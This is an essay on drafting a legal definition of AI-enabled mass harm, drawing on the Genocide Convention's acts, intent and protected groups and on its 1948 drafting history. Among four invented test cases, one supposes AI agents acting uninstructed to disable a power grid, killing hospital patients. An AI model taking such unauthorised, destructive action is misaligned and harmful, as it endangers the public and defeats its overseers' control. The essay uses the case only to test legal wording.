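# Defining AI-enabled mass harm in law: what the Genocide Convention's list of acts and specific intent suggest

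## The Genocide Convention's definition and the AI harms a new definition would have to cover

Genocide is a crime under international law, defined in the United Nations' *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide*, or Genocide Convention. The UN General Assembly approved the treaty on 9 December 1948, and it came into force on 12 January 1951. The Polish lawyer Raphael Lemkin had coined the word "genocide" in 1944, partly in response to the Nazi murder of the Jews, from the Greek *genos* (race or tribe) and the Latin *-cide* (killing). According to the United Nations' *Definitions of Genocide and Related Crimes*, 153 states had ratified the Convention by April 2022. The prohibition of genocide also binds states that have not ratified it, because it is a rule of customary international law.

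AI-enabled mass harm is death, injury or destruction on a large scale to which an AI system materially contributed, whether or not anyone intended it. To punish such harm, or to attach duties or compensation to it, a legislature needs a legal definition that a court can apply to facts. The Genocide Convention is a natural place to look for a model because its drafters had a similar task. They took "genocide", then a new word for a very large wrong, and defined it by five acts and a specific intent. Courts have since applied that definition in cases against soldiers, heads of government and states, most recently in November 2026.

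### How a criminal definition is built

Most definitions of a crime have a few separate parts, and a prosecutor has to prove each of them.

The conduct element (*actus reus*) of a crime consists of the acts its definition requires, and sometimes their results. A death, for example, is part of the conduct element of murder but not of attempted murder.

The mental element (*mens rea*) is the state of mind that a definition requires of the accused. Some crimes require that the accused intended the harm, while others require only recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk that the harm will occur. Under strict liability, a person or company is liable for harm without proof of fault. The most demanding requirement is specific intent (*dolus specialis*), a further aim beyond intending the act itself. In English law, for example, breaking into a house in order to steal is burglary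 even if the person takes nothing.

A definition may also limit who counts as a victim. Anyone can be a victim of murder, but some offences protect only children or only police officers. Finally, the law sets out modes of liability, which are the ways a person can be legally responsible for a crime, such as committing it, ordering it, assisting it or failing to prevent it.

A drafter can accept a wide list of acts if the mental element is narrow, or a low mental element if the harm has to be very grave. The International Court of Justice's judgment in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), on Myanmar's treatment of its Rohingya minority, illustrates this trade-off. Most of the analysis in genocide law concerns the mental element. The judges devoted 96 paragraphs to intent, compared with 62 to the acts, which they took one type at a time, and three to whether the Rohingya are a group the Genocide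 Convention protects.

### Article II, phrase by phrase

Under Article II of the Convention, genocide means any of five acts committed "with intent to destroy, in whole or in part", one of four kinds of group, "as such". The acts are:

- killing members of the group;
- causing them "serious bodily or mental harm";
- deliberately subjecting the group to living conditions designed to destroy it physically, wholly or partly;
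- imposing measures meant to stop its members from having children;
- taking the group's children by force and handing them over to a different group.

This list is closed, so courts cannot add acts to it, but they can interpret the listed acts broadly. In *Akayesu*, which led to the first genocide conviction by an international tribunal, the Rwanda tribunal held that serious harm need not be permanent, and its judgment allowed rape to count as an act of genocide, as the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Introduction to the Definition of Genocide* recounts.

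Only one of the five acts is killing. Martin (2026), in *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)*, points out that the definition requires neither the scale of the Holocaust nor, in principle, any deaths. The clauses on killing and serious harm require that someone be dead or hurt, but those on conditions of life and on births describe measures and their purpose. Under that wording, a policy of starvation qualifies even if the group survives.

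None of these acts is genocide by itself. Forced sterilisation, for instance, fits the clause on preventing births, but Global Challenges' *Genocide and International Law* (2025) notes that courts find it hard to treat it as genocide because they need proof of the intent behind it.

**"Intent to destroy"** is the specific intent. To commit genocide, a soldier who shoots a villager must intend both to kill him and, through that killing and others like it, to destroy the villager's group. The group does not have to perish. Under United Nations guidance, "destroy" means physical destruction, so an intent to wipe out a culture or scatter a population is not enough. Intent also differs from motive. A general whose main goal is to end an insurgency still has the intent if he sets out to end it by destroying an ethnic group. Where there is no direct evidence, genocidal intent must be the only reasonable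 inference from the facts, although it need not be the only intent, as Klamberg (2026) stresses in *The Only Reasonable Inference*.

The words **"in whole or in part"** describe what the perpetrator intends to destroy. He need not intend to destroy every member of the group everywhere, but courts have held that the part he aims at must be "substantial". They have set no minimum number. They consider the part's size relative to the whole group, its prominence, and whether the group could survive without it. They also accept that the part may be the members living in one limited area.

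The definition therefore sets no minimum death toll. A defendant can be convicted of genocide for harming very few people if his acts are part of a wider pattern. In November 2021 a court in Frankfurt convicted a member of Daesh (Islamic State) of genocide against the Yazidis, a religious minority in Iraq. According to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Genocide*, Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the conviction on the basis of serious harm to a girl and her mother, taken together with similar acts by other members. More important for AI, even a million deaths are not genocide if nobody aimed them at a group.

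The Convention protects only **"a national, ethnical, racial or religious group."** It doesn't cover political groups, economic classes, professions or the public at large. Because of this omission, the judges at the Cambodian tribunal confined the genocide charges to crimes against two minorities, the Cham Muslims and the Vietnamese, even though the Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population between 1975 and 1979.

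The words "as such" mean that the target has to be the group, and the perpetrator has to choose victims because they belong to it or because he believes they do. A man who bombs a crowd at random does not commit genocide, no matter how many people in it share a religion.

### What Articles I, III, IV and IX add

In Article I, states confirm that genocide is a crime in peace and in war, and undertake to prevent and punish it. Article III also makes conspiracy, "direct and public incitement", attempt and complicity punishable. Conspiracy, incitement and attempt are inchoate offences, which are complete before the harm occurs, while complicity is a mode of liability for people who help. Article IV applies to "constitutionally responsible rulers, public officials or private individuals", so no office gives immunity, but it does not list companies. Article IX lets any state involved in a dispute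 about the Convention bring that dispute to the International Court of Justice, including disputes over whether a state is itself responsible for genocide.

Later drafters changed almost nothing in Article II. In the 1990s, the UN Security Council put the 1948 definition into the statutes of the Yugoslavia tribunal (Article 4) and the Rwanda tribunal (Article 2). Article 6 of the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court (1998) repeats it, and the only real change is that the opening words refer to "this Statute" instead of the Convention. The case law has also been consistent. Marko Milanovic's *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) finds that most of what the judges wrote about the definition in the Myanmar case restates settled positions of their own court and of the criminal tribunals.

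### One definition, two kinds of court

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) and the International Criminal Court (ICC), both in The Hague, apply this definition. The ICJ decides only cases that states bring against other states, and it cannot convict anyone. The ICC tries individuals for genocide.

In 1948 it was not obvious that the Convention could be used to hold states responsible, since much of it reads like a criminal statute. The International Court of Justice settled the point in the case against Serbia. According to its *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), the judges rejected the argument that the Convention is only about prosecuting individuals. States had agreed in Article I that genocide is a crime and had promised to prevent it, and the judges reasoned that it would be paradoxical if the same states remained free to commit it through their own armies. A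 state that commits genocide bears the ordinary responsibility for breaking a treaty, not criminal responsibility. The court found that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces murdered some 8,000 mostly Muslim men and boys in 1995.

On 19 November 2026 the ICJ went further and held, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya in 2017. ABC News' *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026) reports that this was the court's first such finding against any state. Because the case was a dispute between governments, the resulting obligations fall on Myanmar as a state. According to *ICJ – The Gambia v. Myanmar*, from the UN's investigative body for Myanmar (IIMM), it must investigate suspects and prosecute them where warranted, let displaced Rohingya return safely, and pay compensation,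 with the amount to be set in a later phase. The ruling is binding, but if Myanmar ignores it, the court can do little more than report this to the Security Council.

The ICC can jail people but has a narrower reach. It can act on genocide only if the crime took place in a member state or a member state's national committed it, unless the Security Council refers the situation. The Council referred Darfur in 2005. The ICC issued a warrant for Sudan's president, Omar Al Bashir, in 2009 and a second in 2010 that added genocide charges, but Sudan refused to cooperate. National courts can also try individuals, as the German court did.

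Individuals and states can both be held responsible for the same harm. Article 25(4) of the ICC's statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Rome Statute*, provides that nothing in its rules on individual responsibility affects the responsibility of states. Someone drafting a definition of AI-enabled mass harm therefore has to choose early on whether it will create a crime for people, a breach of duty for governments, or both. Companies, which build most AI systems, fall under neither court's jurisdiction.

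### Four invented test cases

A definition is easier to judge against facts than in the abstract. The following four cases are invented.

- **Case A (invented).** A person uses a model's expert help to release a pathogen, and 4,000 people die.
- **Case B (invented).** AI agents from several companies, instructed by no one to do so, disable a power grid, and 300 hospital patients die.
- **Case C (invented).** A model with 200 million users gives slightly harmful advice, which causes one extra death per million users a year.
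- **Case D (invented).** An army uses an AI system to pick members of an ethnic group for killing, in order to destroy the group.

Case D is closest to what the drafters of 1948 had in mind. The facts match every phrase of Article II, and since Article II doesn't specify weapons or methods, it makes no difference that software chose the names. The army could not escape the conduct element by showing that each strike complied with the laws of war. As EJIL: Talk! explains, the ICJ reaffirmed in 2026 that a killing can count under Article II whether or not those laws forbade it, though compliance may bear on intent. It is harder to say what a new definition would add here. Two overlapping crimes with different standards of proof could let a defendant negotiate a plea to the lesser one. A drafter would also have to consider others involved, such as the company that supplied the system and the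 analyst who approved its lists without knowing what they were for.

In Case A, liability is easier to settle for the person who released the pathogen than for the developer of the model. He caused deaths in a single outbreak, and ordinary murder law covers him if he meant to kill. The Genocide Convention probably does not, because nothing in the facts suggests that he aimed to destroy a protected group, even though the death toll is about half that of Srebrenica. For the developer, a drafter has to decide how much help amounts to a material contribution, and whether it matters that a textbook or a chemist might have given the same help. The drafter also has to consider the developer's state of mind. The developer may have known that the model could do this, tested for the danger and missed it, or never tested.

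The harm in Case B is just as concrete. The grid fails at a known time, and each of the 300 patients has a name and a medical record. But every mental element in existing criminal law describes a state of mind that somebody had, and in Case B nobody had a guilty mind, because nobody told the agents to touch the grid. Blame is also hard to divide, since the agents belong to several companies and the failure may have required all of them. The companies could point to the hospitals' backup power, or to how gravely ill some of the patients already were. A definition that starts at 1,000 deaths would also exclude Case B.

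Case C has the simplest arithmetic but is probably the hardest to put into words. One death per million users a year, with 200 million users, is 200 deaths a year. If nothing changes, the total reaches 4,000 after twenty years, the same as in Case A. But no single event causes these deaths, and no family can know that its relative was one of the 200. About 8,000 in every million people worldwide die each year, so one more is visible only in statistics. The developer might know the rate quite precisely and still not know of a single victim. The case also doesn't specify how many lives the model's good advice saves, and a drafter would have to say whether those count in the developer's favour. Wording broad enough to cover Case C could easily cover ordinary products that cause some deaths, such as cars, painkillers and ladders.

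## Choosing which acts to list

Between 1944 and 1948, lawyers and diplomats cut the conduct element of genocide from a broad account of how an occupier can destroy a nation to the five acts listed in Article II. Their arguments over each cut are on record, and anyone who drafts a list of acts for AI-enabled mass harm will face most of them again.

### From eight techniques to four acts

Lemkin's own concept of genocide covered much more than killing. In *Axis Rule in Occupied Europe* (1944), he described genocide as a coordinated plan to destroy the foundations of a national group's life and sorted the methods into eight "techniques": political, social, cultural, economic, biological, physical, religious and moral. Gavira Díaz (2022), in *The Physical, Biological and Cultural Dimensions of Genocide*, points out that Lemkin barely defined these techniques and mostly catalogued Nazi measures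 under each. For example, he listed the removal of Poland's libraries and museum collections as a cultural technique, and the separation of men from women to lower the birth rate as a biological one.

In Resolution 96(I) of 11 December 1946, the UN General Assembly called genocide "a denial of the right of existence of entire human groups" but listed no acts. The resolution was not binding, though it started the drafting of a treaty.

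The UN Secretariat produced the first full draft in 1947, with advice from Lemkin and two other criminal lawyers, Vespasian Pella of Romania and Henri Donnedieu de Vabres of France. It grouped the acts under three headings:

- **Physical genocide** covered massacres and executions, living conditions likely to kill or weaken people, mutilation and medical experiments, and taking away all means of livelihood.
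- **Biological genocide** covered sterilisation, forced abortion, segregation of the sexes and obstacles to marriage.
- **Cultural genocide** covered forcing children into another group, exiling people who represented the group's culture, banning its language even in private, and destroying its books and monuments.

Pella and Donnedieu de Vabres opposed the cultural heading from the start. They thought it stretched the idea of genocide too far and brought back the earlier system of minority protection under a new name. Lemkin answered that a group cannot go on existing unless it keeps "its spirit and moral unity", even if its members survive.

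In the spring of 1948 an Ad Hoc Committee of seven states, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, wrote a shorter draft. Its Article II listed four acts: killing, impairing physical integrity, imposing conditions of life aimed at causing death, and preventing births. According to a United Nations working paper, the committee moved cultural genocide to a separate Article III partly so that governments could more easily state their views on it. Many governments opposed the notion of cultural genocide, and the committee's chairman feared that putting every form of genocide in one article would be another obstacle to adopting the treaty, according to the United Nations record of the discussion. The draft no longer included the forced transfer of children.

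### The votes of 1948

The General Assembly's legal committee, the Sixth Committee, went through this draft clause by clause in Paris that autumn. The table lists the main votes on the acts. The two votes on cultural genocide come from Gavira Díaz, and the others come from the official meeting records.

| Date | Proposal | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 October | Give the acts only as examples (Soviet Union) | 6 | 30 | 2 | Failed |
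| 23 October | Conditions of life calculated to destroy the group | 23 | 7 | 7 | Passed |
| 23 October | Measures to prevent births | 30 | 0 | 3 | Passed |
| 23 October | Driving people from their homes (Syria) | 5 | 29 | 8 | Failed |
| 23 October | Forced transfer of children (Greece) | 20 | 13 | 13 | Passed |
| 25 October | Leave out cultural genocide | 25 | 16 | 4 | Passed |
| 9 December (full Assembly) | Restore cultural genocide (Soviet Union) | 14 | 31 | 10 | Failed |

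The committee had decided at an earlier meeting that the list would be closed, and the vote of 22 October confirmed this. The Soviet delegate, Platon Morozov, wanted the acts to serve only as examples, because nobody could foresee what forms of genocide "criminal minds" might invent in future. Peru's delegate replied that the words "for example" would make the list vague, and Cuba's delegate did not want the treaty's scope to extend too far. Because courts could not add to a closed list later, each state had to get its own experience into the text at once. According to the United Nations record of that day, China's delegate said that Japan had used narcotics against the Chinese population, with effects less spectacular than those of the gas chambers but just as destructive. He feared that a clause on "physical integrity" would not cover this. Britain's delegate objected that mental harm with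 no effect on the body could not physically destroy a group. India suggested adding "or mental" to meet the Chinese concern, and the Convention now includes the words "serious bodily or mental harm".

The next day, in the debate recorded in the United Nations' *Eighty-second meeting* (1948), Greece made the same kind of argument for listing the transfer of children. Its delegate said that because the list was restrictive, the convention would not cover this act unless the committee included it. The American delegate, John Maktos, asked what difference it made to a group's survival whether someone prevented a birth half an hour beforehand or took the baby half an hour afterwards. Uruguay's delegate thought that a treaty which condemned preventing births should also condemn abducting infants and raising them as enemies of their own people.

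Morozov replied that there were many recorded murders of children but no recorded case of anyone destroying a group by transferring its children. He added that the other clauses would apply where the aim really was to destroy the group. Belgium's delegate found the wording vague and asked whether the transfer had to be permanent and whether purely religious or cultural reasons would be enough. Greece was then in a civil war, and when its delegate mentioned the removal of Greek children, Poland's delegate complained that he had given the matter a political slant. The clause passed with 20 votes, while 26 delegations voted against it or abstained.

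Syria had proposed a clause for adults on the same day, covering measures that force members of a group to abandon their homes. Britain's delegate called this a serious problem but not genocide, and Maktos thought the clause strayed too far from the original concept. The committee rejected it by 29 votes to 5.

Two days later the committee removed cultural genocide. According to Carstens in *Cultural Genocide's Surrogates*, some states thought the subject belonged in the UN's human rights work, others found the idea too vague for a criminal offence, and a vocal group thought it less grave. Denmark's delegate thought a treaty lacked a sense of proportion if it covered "both mass murders in gas chambers and the closing of libraries". When the Soviet Union tried to restore the article in the full General Assembly on 9 December, Byelorussia's delegate supported the attempt, recalling that the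 Nazis had made the destruction of cultural centres an essential part of their work in the occupied territories.

When the debate continued that afternoon, in the United Nations' *Hundred and seventy-ninth plenary meeting* (1948), Ricardo Alfaro of Panama, who had chaired the Sixth Committee, called the text a "common denominator" between nations. William Schabas, a leading scholar of genocide law whom Carstens quotes, believes the Assembly could agree on a convention only because it chose a narrow definition. That is plausible but hard to prove. Even with a narrow definition, the United States did not ratify the Convention until 1988.

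### What happened to the acts left out

Cultural destruction now serves in genocide law as evidence of intent. A person does not commit genocide by burning a group's libraries and shrines, but if he also kills its members, a prosecutor can use the burning to help show that he meant to destroy the group. The International Court of Justice accepted this use in Bosnia's case against Serbia, and according to Carstens, the criminal tribunals have done the same.

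The transfer of children is the only act from the Secretariat's cultural heading that survived, and it fits awkwardly in the Convention's list. In 1996 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, classed it as "biological" genocide without explaining why, although Gavira Díaz notes that both Lemkin's writings and the drafting history suggest otherwise. The classification matters because of the intent requirement. If "destroy" means physical destruction, a government that takes children to assimilate them has committed a listed act but may lack the required intent.

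Canada's residential schools show how hard it can be to decide whether a listed act covers a particular case. For more than a century these schools separated Indigenous children from their families and punished many of them for speaking their own languages. In 2015 Canada's Truth and Reconciliation Commission called this "cultural genocide", a term with no force under the Convention. Others argue that the child-transfer clause applies directly, and in 2022 the House of Commons asked the federal government to recognise the schools as genocide. In 1948 the Dutch delegate had asked whether forcing children into schools of a different language or religion would count as genocide, but the committee voted without settling the question.

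Later attempts to change the list failed. UN studies in the 1970s and 1980s discussed adding cultural genocide but produced no agreement, and the International Law Commission rejected the idea in the 1990s. The Commission also considered treating the five acts as examples, as Morozov had wanted, but kept the list exhaustive.

The rules on cultural property in war, the crime of persecution, and human rights treaties have since come to cover some of what the Convention left out. Carstens calls these bodies of law "surrogates". The ICC, for instance, has prosecuted people over the damage to the historic site of Timbuktu. Carstens argues that the surrogates now protect cultural heritage better than a wider definition of genocide would, because prosecutors would still have to prove specific intent under that definition. Other law now covers deportation too. The act Syria proposed listing in 1948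 is close to what people now call ethnic cleansing, and the ICC can try it as a crime against humanity.

Leaving an act off a closed list does less damage if other law covers it. There was little such law in 1948, and there is still little for many AI harms. A drafter who leaves an act out should therefore be able to name the law that will cover it.

### Why criminal law favours a closed list

The main argument for a closed list is the principle of legality, *nullum crimen sine lege* ("no crime without law"). A court may convict people only of something that was already a crime when they did it. The UN General Assembly included this rule in Article 11 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which it adopted on 10 December 1948, the day after it approved the Genocide Convention.

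The principle also limits how judges read a definition. Under the ICC's Rome Statute, they must interpret the definition of a crime strictly, may not extend it by analogy, and must resolve any ambiguity in favor of the accused. A judge who thinks that flooding a town with addictive drugs is as bad as poisoning its wells can't convict for that reason alone. The judge has to find that the drugs caused "serious bodily or mental harm" within the ordinary meaning of those words.

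The rule exists because people should be able to find out in advance what the law forbids, and because legislatures, not judges, should create crimes. Both reasons apply to AI. An engineer who could go to prison for releasing a model needs to know beforehand which releases are criminal.

The principle of legality restricts punishment, however, and not every law about AI-enabled mass harm has to punish. A rule that only requires developers to report incidents or contribute to a compensation fund can use looser wording without the same unfairness. The principle also allows some open-ended phrases, as in the law on crimes against humanity.

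### The residual clause in crimes against humanity

Article 7 of the Rome Statute lists ten kinds of act, including murder, extermination, enslavement, deportation, torture and persecution. An eleventh item, Article 7(1)(k), is a residual clause covering "other inhumane acts of a similar character" that intentionally cause great suffering or serious injury to the body or to mental or physical health.

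The ICC's clause on "other inhumane acts" covers only acts that resemble the listed ones in nature and gravity and cause a serious result. Like every crime against humanity, the act must also form part of a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population, carried out under the policy of a state or an organisation, and the accused must know of that attack. An isolated cruel act by a private person therefore does not qualify, however grave it is. An AI statute that copied the phrase "other inhumane acts" without these limits would be far broader than the ICC's clause.

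Even with these limits, judges can disagree about what a residual clause covers. The Special Court for Sierra Leone, which the UN and the country's government set up after its civil war, tried commanders whose fighters had forced women and girls to live as their "wives". Prosecutors charged this as an "other inhumane act". The trial judges dismissed the charge in 2007 because they thought the listed crime of sexual slavery already covered the evidence. The appeal judges disagreed in 2008, holding that forced marriage was a distinct inhumane act. The court could use the clause to recognise a wrong that the drafters had missed, but nobody could have been sure beforehand that it would.

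The court's founding chief prosecutor, David Crane, now wants to use the same route for a different wrong. He advised the Global Accountability Network, a group of practitioners and law students, on *Mass Destruction as a Crime Against Humanity* (Lane, Liniova and colleagues, 2026), a white paper published in May 2026. The paper proposes a crime of destroying the civilian objects that a population needs for its "survival, dignity, or security", such as homes, hospitals, water systems and power grids. Its examples are Russia's campaign in Ukraine and Israel's in Gaza.

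The white paper describes two ways to prosecute mass destruction. States could amend Article 7 to add Mass Destruction as a twelfth crime against humanity, much as campaigners want to amend the Statute to add ecocide. An amendment would give the crime a name and clear elements, but it would be slow and would bind only the states that accept it. Alternatively, prosecutors could charge the same conduct now as an "other inhumane act". Lane and colleagues argue that this would respect the principle of legality, because it is enough that the accused could have foreseen that the conduct was inhumane under international law, even if no court had punished it before.

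They require a less demanding mental element than genocide law does. The perpetrator must know of the wider attack and must either intend the destruction or know that it is virtually certain to follow. He need not want to wipe out a group. They reject specific intent because a campaign of this kind involves many scattered people who carry out the same policy without sharing a purpose.

The draft has two weaknesses that anyone writing a similar text can learn from. Its version of the residual clause counts serious injury to "human dignity" as a sufficient result, but Article 7(1)(k) mentions only suffering and injury to body or health. A court bound to strict construction would probably reject the addition. The draft is also inconsistent about when destruction is criminal. In the explanation, destruction is criminal if it is wanton, disproportionate *or* unnecessary, but the list of elements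 requires that military necessity did not justify the destruction *and* that the incidental harm was manifestly excessive. If the elements were read literally, a commander who levelled an empty school for no military reason would be acquitted as long as the incidental harm was modest.

The proposal's description of the act is its most useful part for AI. Case B, in which agents disable a power grid and 300 patients die, fits the phrase "rendered useless" almost exactly. It still would not be Mass Destruction, because there was no attack on civilians and nobody intended the damage or knew it would happen.

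### The purpose test in the Chemical Weapons Convention

A third way to draft is to write a general formula instead of a list of acts. Resolution 96(I) did this in 1946, but its formula was closer to a moral judgement than to a test that a court could apply. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, has a more exact formula.

Many chemicals that can kill also have ordinary uses, which gave the Chemical Weapons Convention a drafting problem that the Genocide Convention did not have. Chlorine, for example, purifies drinking water, but armies have used it as a weapon since the First World War. The treaty therefore treats every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. A waterworks may hold tonnes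 of chlorine, but an interest in chemistry would not justify keeping a nerve agent in a garage.

The treaty also contains lists, called schedules, but these mainly determine which chemicals states must declare and inspectors may check. The definition of a chemical weapon does not depend on them. This mattered in 2018, when attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok nerve agent that was not on any schedule but was still prohibited as a chemical weapon. States added Novichok agents to the schedules the next year.

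The formula is harder to apply to AI than to chemicals because it depends on somebody's purpose. A stock of chemicals normally has an owner, and an inspector can ask what the owner wants it for. A general-purpose model has millions of users with different purposes, and the developer's purpose is nearly always lawful. In Case A, the formula would cover the man who released the pathogen but probably not the company whose model helped him. In Case B, no human purpose lay behind the agents' action, and in Case C, the purpose was to give good advice. Only Case D is easy to decide, because the army wanted the system for killing.

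The rule on types and quantities may carry over better, because it compares what a person holds with its stated purpose. A regulator could ask whether a model's abilities and access are consistent with its declared use. A system sold to answer questions about hotel bookings does not need detailed knowledge about growing dangerous viruses, and an agent that schedules maintenance does not need permission to shut down a grid. This test works less well for models sold for every purpose.

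### Listing harms to people or listing what a model does

A drafter who wants a list must also decide whether it should contain harms to people or actions by a model. Most of the Convention's acts are things done to people, and none refers to a weapon or a technology. An AI statute could likewise list harms such as death, serious injury or illness, serious mental harm, and loss of the water, power, food or medical care that a population needs to live. Or it could list what a model does, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, breaking into computer systems, or acting outside the control of the people responsible for it. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, combines the two approaches.

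**A list of harms** covers at least the conduct element of all four test cases. People die in each case, and the list applies whether the cause was a pathogen, a failed power line or bad advice. Such a list would also rarely need updating, because the ways people can suffer change very little.

A list of outcomes such as deaths does not mention AI, so the rest of the definition has to separate a catastrophe from an ordinary product risk. The list also gives developers little guidance before release, because engineers cannot test for a requirement as broad as "do not cause deaths."

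A list limited to bodily harm may also be too narrow. Suppose that AI agents emptied the savings accounts of ten million people, or helped a small group take over a government without injuring anyone. Many people would call either event a catastrophe, but neither is on the list above. Adding such harms would cover more of what people fear from AI, but it would make the definition vaguer and probably win it fewer votes. The drafters of the Genocide Convention faced a similar choice over cultural genocide, which they left out.

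**A list of model behaviours** lets the law apply before anyone is hurt. A developer can test before release whether a model gives expert help with a pathogen, and can hold it back if it does. But each item covers only what its words describe. Case A fits the item on biological weapons. Case B is uncertain, because a court might not call it breaking in if the agents had valid passwords and used them in a way that nobody expected. Case C fits none of the three behaviours, because the model did what its makers built it to do, only slightly badly. Case D would probably fall outside the list too, since picking names from a database is neither a break-in nor a loss of control.

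These lists also go out of date quickly. A legislator writing one in 2020 would probably have included forged videos and biased credit scores, but not agents from several companies acting together on a power grid. Future forms of genocide have been less of a problem for the Convention than Morozov feared, because its clauses describe what is done to people. His warning would have proved right within a few years for a list of model behaviours.

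Some listed behaviours are also innocent in certain contexts. Vaccine researchers need expert help with pathogens, and safety testers try to make models misbehave so that developers can fix the faults. A behaviour list needs exceptions for such work, or the people looking for dangers would be the most exposed to prosecution. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes similar exceptions for research and protection.

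The Chemical Weapons Convention suggests a way to combine the lists. The statute would name the harms in a closed list that courts can construe strictly. A schedule, which a regulator could amend each year, would name the model behaviours that developers must test for and report. If the schedule missed a new behaviour, developers would have no specific duty to test for it, but the statute would still cover a person who used that behaviour to kill thousands of people. To respect the principle of legality, any penalty for ignoring a change to the schedule should apply only to conduct after the regulator has published that change.

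### Signs that a list is too short or too loose

The simplest way to check a draft list of acts is to test it against real and invented disasters and examine why any fall outside it. The list should exclude cases where the harm was minor, but it is too short if it excludes a case because the perpetrator used a method the drafters had not heard of. Cases from other industries, such as a poisoned water supply or a faulty aircraft part, are useful tests with an AI system replacing the original cause, since nobody chose them to suit the draft.

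Strained interpretation is another sign that the list may be missing a harm. The Rwanda tribunal could treat rape as "serious bodily or mental harm" because it plainly is. A prosecutor who described the theft of ten million people's savings as "serious mental harm" would have a weaker case. If prosecutors often have to make such arguments, the legislature should add the missing harm by name.

A drafter can test whether a list is too loose by giving the same facts to several lawyers who have not discussed them. The lawyers may well disagree about what the defendant knew, but if they agree on the facts and still disagree about whether the act is on the list, as the judges in Sierra Leone did over forced marriage, people who want to obey the law will also have trouble telling what it covers. If most of the test cases are covered only by a residual clause such as "other similar acts", the drafter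 should add the common ones to the list by name.

Drafters can also use the Danish delegate's 1948 objection as a test, by asking whether someone convicted of the least serious act on the list deserves the same label as someone who released a plague. "Spreading false information" would fail, because it covers a fake restaurant review as well as a forged evacuation order that sends people into a flood. Drafters can cut the item or keep only the part that belongs on the list, such as false emergency instructions that cause deaths.

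## Choosing whose harm counts and how much of it

A list of acts doesn't settle whose deaths and injuries count or how many there must be. The Genocide Convention tightly restricts who counts as a victim but sets no minimum number. American state laws on advanced AI do roughly the opposite. California's SB 53, for example, covers harm to anyone, but only if there are more than 50 victims or more than a billion dollars in damage.

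### How political groups dropped out of the Convention

Resolution 96(I) of 1946 mentioned the destruction of "racial, religious, political and other groups", and both early drafts of the treaty protected political groups. When the Sixth Committee reached Article II on 7 October 1948, Brazil's delegate, Gilberto Amado, wanted political groups removed. According to the United Nations' *Sixty-Ninth Meeting* (1948), he argued that genocide was possible only against groups that were "stable and permanent". He said genocide grew out of deep racial or religious hatred, while political struggles in Latin America were sometimes violent but always short-lived. He also opposed an American proposal to add economic groups, because national law and the human rights texts then being drafted could protect their members.

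The stability argument is weak, because the Convention protects religious and national groups even though people change their religion and nationality. Other delegates had the more practical worry that the treaty would hamper government action against subversive movements at home.

In October the committee voted 29 to 3, with 9 abstentions, to keep political groups in the convention. Supporters included the United States and Cuba. In late November the committee reversed itself at the request of the United States, by 22 votes to 6 with 12 abstentions. The American delegation had concluded that many states would otherwise reject the convention. According to a United Nations record of the debate, its delegate later told the committee that the delegation had given way to win unanimous approval and was surprised when the Soviet Union abstained anyway.

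The Convention therefore protects these four groups largely because of a bargain over ratification. Paul Behrens, a law professor at Edinburgh, calls the selection arbitrary. *The Concept of Genocide and the Partial Destruction of the National Group* criticizes it more harshly, arguing that leaving out political groups let the delegates treat genocide as irrational bigotry, unrelated to the usual reasons states oppress people.

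### The Cambodian dead outside the definition

The omission left most of the Khmer Rouge's victims outside the Cambodian tribunal's genocide convictions. In 2018 the tribunal convicted Nuon Chea, the regime's second-in-command, of genocide against the Cham and the Vietnamese, and Khieu Samphan, its head of state, of genocide against the Vietnamese. But most of the victims were ethnic Khmer, like most of the regime's leaders. They included city dwellers, officials of the previous government and party members suspected of treason.

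The tribunal still punished both men for these deaths. It convicted them of crimes against humanity, including murder, extermination and persecution on political grounds, and sentenced them to life in prison. Crimes against humanity had covered such victims since the Nuremberg trials. The Nuremberg charter of 1945, which Tablet's *The Long and Tortured History of Genocide* quotes, referred to crimes against "any civilian population" and to persecution on "political, racial or religious grounds".

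Leaving some groups out of the Genocide Convention mattered most for the duties of states. The Gambia sued Myanmar under the Convention over the Rohingya. To sue Cambodia in the same way over its Khmer victims, a state would have had to persuade the International Court of Justice that they were a protected group. There is still no general treaty on crimes against humanity that lets states bring such cases.

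Lawyers have tried three ways around the restriction:

- **Reading the list broadly.** In *Akayesu*, the Rwanda tribunal suggested that the drafters meant to protect "any stable and permanent group". Later trial judges did not adopt this view. Behrens (2024), in *Finding the Right Victim*, objects that the treaty names its groups, and that a defendant could not have foreseen liability for destroying one that the drafters may have left out on purpose.
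- **Describing the victims differently.** Political opponents are also part of a nation, so killing them can count as the partial destruction of a national group. Lithuania's courts eventually took this route. They had convicted a former Soviet security officer of genocide over the killing of two anti-Soviet partisans in 1953. In 2015 the European Court of Human Rights ruled, by nine votes to eight, that the conviction was retroactive punishment, because the law of genocide in 1953 did not cover political groups. In 2019 it accepted a similar conviction, after Lithuanian judges had explained why the partisans were a significant part of the national and ethnic group.
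- **Passing a wider law.** France's penal code adds any group defined by an "arbitrary criterion", and the Republic of the Congo has copied the wording.

A wider law is the cleanest solution for future cases. Describing opponents as part of the nation works where they stood for national survival, as the Lithuanian judges thought. But if every opposition party qualified, the words "as such" would have little effect.

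Even the four named groups can be hard to identify. In 2005 a UN commission on Darfur found that the attackers and the tribes they attacked shared a language and a religion and often intermarried, so it relied on how the two sides saw each other. The Yugoslavia tribunal also held that a group needs a positive identity, so "non-Serbs" do not qualify. Behrens thinks atheists would probably fall outside the Convention for the same reason.

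### What "in part" means: Srebrenica

The number of people matters under the Convention only indirectly, through the rule that the targeted part of a group must be substantial. The leading authority on that rule is the Yugoslavia tribunal's 2004 appeal judgment in *Krstić*, the case of a Bosnian Serb general.

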